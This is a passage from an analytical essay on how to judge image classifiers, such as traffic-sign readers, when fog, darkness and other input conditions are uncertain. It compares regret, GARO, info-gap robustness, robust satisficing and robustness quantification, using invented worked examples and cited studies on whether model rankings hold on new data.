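Regulators can respond in part by limiting approval to what the evidence supports, for example by allowing A only in daylight. Such an approval is useful only if drivers stop using A when it gets dark, or if the car forces them to stop. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend a new assessment after changes that could affect an audit's conclusion.

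A classifier that passes in each of two conditions may still fail when they occur together, so combinations need separate attention. ISO/IEC's draft would require testers to examine meaningful combinations as well as single disturbances. C, for example, passes at 70% both in fog and at night. If fog and darkness each reduced accuracy by the same proportion together as they do separately, C would read about 65% of signs on a foggy night, and A only about 40%. Real effects may not combine so simply.

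### Which part of the argument survives

The claim that beating rivals doesn't make a system safe enough is well supported. Even the US medical device route depends on someone having accepted the predicate device, and a regulator who looks only at regret can't tell whether the systems on the market are good or terrible. Regulators therefore need to know how well a system performs, though they may work this out from a relative measure and its reference value. They may also compare the system's performance with that of careful drivers, past accident rates or whatever people would use instead. The claim that regulation needs absolute measures is too broad if it rules out such comparisons.

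The claim about thresholds is also sound, though a regulator can restrict a system's use instead of accepting or refusing it outright. Even restricting a system to daylight requires deciding how much accuracy is enough in daylight. But the argument doesn't settle who should choose the number, which is where the European rules are currently weakest. Two providers could sell identical copies of B, one with a guaranteed minimum of 65% under each altered condition and the other with a minimum of 75%. The first would pass its test and the second would fail, although both would misread the same signs.

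## Whether relative benchmarks suit large input uncertainty

A road authority that doesn't know how foggy its roads will be can't predict how many signs a classifier will misread. It may still be able to predict which of two classifiers will misread fewer, because fog makes the task harder for both. This is the reasoning behind the advice to use relative measures when the inputs are very uncertain.

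### Where the advice comes from

In finance, *Robust portfolio choice with learning in the framework of regret* (2012) calls relative regret "a natural objective when there is concern about parameter uncertainty or model ambiguity". For each possible description of the market, relative regret compares a portfolio's wealth with that of an imaginary investor who knows that description is correct and invests optimally. A good portfolio does well against all of these investors.

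In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) apply regret to climate policy. They combined published assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 different models. Experts don't agree on how likely each model is to be right, so the researchers assigned no probabilities. They found the best policy for each model, tested all 100 policies in all 100 models, and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. That policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years sooner than a policy that maximises average welfare by treating every model as equally likely.

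The main reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. But regret may not explain the whole thirty-year gap. The candidate with the lowest mean regret also reaches zero in 2050, and with equal weights, that candidate should also have the highest mean performance. Rennels and colleagues optimised the equal-weight policy separately instead of picking it from the 100 candidates, which may explain part of the gap.

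McPhail and colleagues intend all eleven of their metrics for deep uncertainty, including the absolute ones, and don't make the choice depend on how large the uncertainty is. If a system has to satisfy a hard constraint, such as a fixed budget for restoring a stream, they recommend a threshold measure. A table in *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change* lists regret as a relative criterion and the fraction of scenarios that meet requirements as an absolute one.

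Large uncertainty rules out metrics that need reliable probabilities, but many absolute and relative metrics work without them. Relative measures are therefore better suited to large uncertainty only if the comparison removes some of it.

### What a comparison cancels

Let X and Y be the accuracy of two models under a condition that nobody can predict. The variance of the difference between them is

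Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the two models tend to do well and badly under the same conditions. The larger the covariance, the more of the uncertainty cancels.

Suppose the accuracy of three new invented classifiers depends on the severity of the fog, s, which could be anything from 0 to 10.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | s = 0 | s = 4 | s = 10 |
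|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 92 − 4s | 92 | 76 | 52 |
| H | 88 − 4s | 88 | 72 | 48 |
| J | 88 − 3s | 88 | 76 | 58 |

The accuracies of G and H could each fall anywhere in a 40-point range, but G is always exactly 4 points ahead. If every severity is equally likely, each score has a standard deviation of 11.5 points and the difference has a standard deviation of zero. A buyer choosing between G and H doesn't need to know how severe the fog will be.

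The comparison between G and J is less helpful. G's lead is 4 − s, so it falls from 4 points in clear air to −6 in the thickest fog, and J is better above a severity of 4. The standard deviation of the lead is only 2.9 points, so most of the uncertainty has cancelled, but what remains is enough to change which classifier is better.

The uncertainty therefore cancels only if the unknown factor changes both models' accuracies by similar amounts, and a high correlation is not enough. Across noise, blur, fog and night, the accuracies of the earlier classifiers A and B have a correlation of 0.91. If the four conditions are equally likely, the standard deviation is 15.2 points for A's accuracy, 6.1 for B's and 9.9 for the difference between them. The difference is more uncertain than B's accuracy because A's accuracy varies much more than B's across conditions.

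The argument works best when the uncertainty comes from which test images happened to be selected. When the town compared B with its update, B2, on the same 1,000 night images, the standard error of the difference was about 1.1 points. It would have been about 2.1 points with a separate sample for each model, because one sample could have contained more difficult images than the other.

Comparing models can also help when the test conditions include some where every model does badly, as they may if testers don't know what to expect. Suppose they add an unlit road on a moonless night, where A, B and C each read 5% of signs. All three now tie on worst-case accuracy, as many of the Adelaide water plans tied at 0% reliability. Their largest regrets are still 18, 10 and 18 points, because none of them beats the others on the unlit road. But the pass fraction, an absolute measure, still separates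 the models too, at 3/5, 2/5 and 4/5.

### Do models keep their order on new data?

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence on whether real models respond similarly to unfamiliar inputs. It introduced ImageNetV2, the imitation of ImageNet described earlier, and a similar new test set for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set, but the models' ranking barely changed.

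The change in difficulty widened the gaps between models, however, because the better models lost less accuracy than the others. Each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. For ImageNet the figure was about 1.1.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a close relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for satellite images and wildlife camera photographs too. The relationship was much weaker for tissue samples from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studied the same tissue data and found sets of models in which higher accuracy on familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy on a new one. This can happen if a model learns a shortcut, such as the colour of one hospital's stain, that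 stops working elsewhere.

Shortcuts may also explain why the reassuring results are so common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks don't include the changes that would make shortcuts harmful, so models that rely on shortcuts can keep their high rank on the new data. More recent evidence is also mixed. In Windmann and colleagues' sensor-fault tests, the order of the forecasting models could change between clean data and the worst fault.

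The evidence for stable rankings is strongest when researchers collect the new data in much the same way as the old data. This is a problem for the advice, which is meant for cases where the inputs could be very different. A buyer can at least check whether the order is stable across the conditions already tested. A, B and C have the same order under noise and blur (a Kendall's tau of 1), but the order reverses at night (−1), which is a good reason not to assume that any ranking of these three will hold in snow.

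### Regret when nobody knows the size of the error

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, study decisions based on a prediction that is usually accurate but could be very wrong. They call such predictions "wild" and consider them typical of modern machine learning. An engineer might prove a limit on the error, but the limit is too high to be useful for planning.

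They argue that ordinary regret can make matters worse here. One of their examples is the choice of a site for a delivery hub when customers' locations are uncertain. The cost is the average squared distance from the hub to a customer, which has two parts:

cost = (spread of the customers) + (squared distance from the hub to their average location).

The spread is the same for every site, so it cancels when a site is compared with the best one, leaving only the squared distance between them as regret. But some futures are so bad because their spread is large. A planner who minimises the largest regret gives as much weight to futures in which the customers live close together as to those in which they live far apart. In the paper's example, the site with the smallest maximum regret did worse than the site chosen by trusting the prediction, both when the prediction was right and in the worst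 case for every size of error.

Their alternative, called GARO, uses a different reference point. Let v(x, γ) be the highest cost of decision x if the prediction is wrong by at most γ. The adversarial regret is

A(x, γ) = v(x, γ) − min v(y, γ),

where the minimum is over all available decisions y. Ordinary regret compares a decision with the best choice for someone who knows exactly what will happen. Adversarial regret compares it with the best choice for someone who knows only how large the error could be and prepares for the worst. GARO chooses the decision with the smallest α for which

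A(x, γ) ≤ α φ(γ) for every γ under consideration.

The function φ determines how much extra cost is acceptable at each size of error. α limits the extra cost in absolute terms if φ is always 1, and as a proportion of the best choice's cost if φ equals that cost.

G and J can illustrate the calculation. Suppose a forecast predicts clear air (s = 0), and the true severity could be anything up to 10. The error is the percentage of signs misread.

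| Possible error γ | Worst cost of G | Worst cost of J | G's adversarial regret | J's adversarial regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 48 | 42 | 6 | 0 |

J is better in absolute terms, because it is never more than 4 points behind the benchmark, while G can be 6 behind. G is better in proportional terms, because its worst excess is 6 on a benchmark of 42, or 14%, while J's is 4 on a benchmark of 8, or 50%. The choice of φ can therefore decide the result, and the buyer still has to justify that choice.

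The worst-case costs in this example rise linearly. For such problems, Kurtz and van Parys prove that checking the smallest and largest errors is enough if φ is concave, as both versions of φ are here. GARO then balances the loss when the prediction is right against the loss when it is as wrong as possible.

The guarantee holds whatever the actual error γ* turns out to be, provided it is within the range considered:

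actual cost of x ≤ min v(y, γ*) + α φ(γ*).

Nobody has to estimate how likely each error is. But α can be large, and then no decision stays close to the benchmark at every size of error.

Kurtz and van Parys tested the methods on an artificial problem in which a buyer chooses quantities of 50 items to reach a required total weight at the lowest cost, while prices are uncertain. They combined five versions of the problem with five sets of 5,000 randomly generated price lists, and repeated this for three kinds of price distribution. For ordinary bell-shaped distributions, most settings of GARO balanced average and worst-case cost better than the other methods did. The regret method either returned the same solution as trusting the prediction or performed very poorly.

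Conventional robust optimisation, which minimises the worst-case cost within an assumed error, did well only when the assumed error was tiny, and its guarantee then covered none of the test cases. GARO's guarantees were tighter than those of the other methods for almost all of the test data. But when a few prices were extremely high, some settings of GARO had higher worst-case costs than most of the alternatives. GARO also took about six seconds on the bell-shaped data, while the others took about one second or less.

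These results support relative benchmarks for very uncertain inputs, but not the usual version of regret. The comparison with regret is also less direct than it looks, because the researchers considered only the price lists in the training data, as an exact calculation was too slow.

### Start with the required performance

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, takes the opposite approach. The user first fixes a required performance, then calculates how far conditions can move from an expected case before a model fails to meet it. For a required accuracy τ, the robustness of model x is the largest h for which

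f(x, s) ≥ τ for every condition s within a distance h of the expected one.

This is an absolute measure, since it involves no other model, and it needs no frequencies. It resembles the smallest harmful perturbation from the section on thresholds, except that the distance is between conditions instead of between images. If the expected condition is clear air, the three classifiers can withstand the following fog severities:

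| Required accuracy | G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 60% | 8 | 7 | 9.3 |

G is the most robust if the town needs 80% accuracy, and J is if 60% is enough. Their order reverses at 76% accuracy, where their lines cross. The town still doesn't know how thick the fog will be, but it can ask a meteorologist whether a severity of 8 is plausible, which is easier than asking for the probability of every severity.

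McPhail and colleagues left info-gap theory out of their analysis because it measures robustness only around one expected future, which they consider unsuitable for deep uncertainty. Suppose severity ranges from 0 to 10 and the expected case is 2. Model K meets the requirement everywhere except between 3 and 3.5, and model L meets it only up to 4. The nearest failure is 1 away from the expected case for K and 2 away for L, so L has the higher info-gap robustness, even though K passes over 95% of the range and L over only 40%.

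Ben-Haim replies to this kind of criticism that the range of conditions has no fixed limit, so the analysis isn't confined to a small neighbourhood. This reply doesn't help K, because the calculation stops at the first failure, however well the model does beyond it. A better reply is that many disturbances only get worse with distance. For G, H and J, nothing beyond the first failure could change the result.

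Users can also repeat the calculation from several expected cases. Researchers who study attacks already do something similar, measuring a separate distance from each of thousands of images. The objection is therefore weaker for image classifiers than for a water plan with a single forecast, though the images must still be reasonably representative.

McPhail and colleagues also object that the method assumes all uncertain factors move away from the expected case at the same rate. A user can give each factor its own scale, for instance by counting one step of fog as two steps of noise. The result then depends on the chosen scales, which may be as hard to justify as a probability.

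### Limiting how fast performance falls short

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023, also begins with a target. It allows a model to miss the target when conditions change, but looks for the model whose shortfall grows most slowly. With clear air as the expected condition, a model's fragility is the smallest k for which

τ − f(x, s) ≤ k s for every severity s.

With a target of 85%, the fragility is 3.3 for G, 3.7 for H and 2.7 for J, so J is best. Info-gap theory ranks G above J for the same target, because G meets it up to a severity of 1.75 and J only up to 1. A buyer who can't accept any shortfall should prefer G, and one who can accept a gradual shortfall should prefer J.

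Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, study the method for training models. The distance is then between the training data and any other possible mix of data, and the target is a loss slightly higher than the lowest achievable on the training data. If that lowest loss is 20 and the tolerance is 10%, the target is 22. The expected loss on other data is then at most

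22 + k × (distance from the training data).

This is an absolute limit, but its value depends on a distance that the user doesn't know. Even without any shift, estimating the distance between a sample and its source can take an enormous amount of data. In the bound that Li and colleagues use, halving the error for ten-dimensional data takes about a thousand times as many examples, and images have far more dimensions. In their experiments, robust satisficing did better than ordinary training when data were scarce or the test data had shifted.

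Kurtz and van Parys are less impressed by robust satisficing. They prove that, under common mathematical assumptions, at least one robust satisficing solution is also a conventional robust solution for some assumed size of error, so choosing a target indirectly chooses that size. The method can still be useful, since a manager may find it easier to name an acceptable cost than a distance between distributions. Li and colleagues found the method less sensitive to its setting than conventional robust optimisation, whereas Kurtz and van Parys found its results on the purchasing problem sensitive to the target.

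### How much uncertainty a single answer can survive

The same idea can apply to individual answers. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure how far a classifier's probabilities could be wrong before its answer changes, regardless of how wrong they actually are. Their method is for classifiers that estimate the joint probability of each answer and input. One version mixes the estimated distribution with an arbitrary other distribution and finds the largest share of the mixture that cannot change the answer. If Δ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the two most likely answers, that share is

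r = Δ / (1 + Δ).

An unusual input has a low joint probability with every answer, so its r is low even if the classifier is confident. For example, if a classifier assigns an input a probability of 0.0001 and is 95% confident in its answer, Δ is less than 0.000095, so very little contamination is needed to change the answer.

When there are only two possible answers, the exact figure for the one-in-10,000 input is 0.00009, and replacing 0.01% of the distribution could change the answer.

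In the 2025 experiments on artificial data, common measures of uncertainty became less useful when training data were scarce or the test data had shifted, while the robustness measures still worked well. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) then used 14 real datasets, rejecting the least reliable answers first and recording the accuracy of the rest. Robustness measures could do better than uncertainty measures, whether or not the test data had shifted, and combining the two could do better than either alone. None of these measures requires a rival model or a forecast of the inputs, though an answer that is robust to a lot of uncertainty can still be wrong.

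### When the best model isn't good enough

Suppose the town requires 70% accuracy. G meets this up to a severity of 5.5 and J up to 6. In thicker fog, J is still the better of the two, with a regret of zero, but neither meets the requirement. At a severity of 10, J misreads 42% of signs. GARO has the same limitation, because it guarantees only that the cost stays close to a benchmark, and the benchmark rises with the fog.

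A comparison is enough if the town has to buy one of the two systems and can't influence how people use it. Usually the town has other options, such as leaving sign reading to the driver in thick fog. To decide when to do that, it needs to know that J's accuracy falls below 70% at a severity of 6, even if nobody knows how often such fog occurs.
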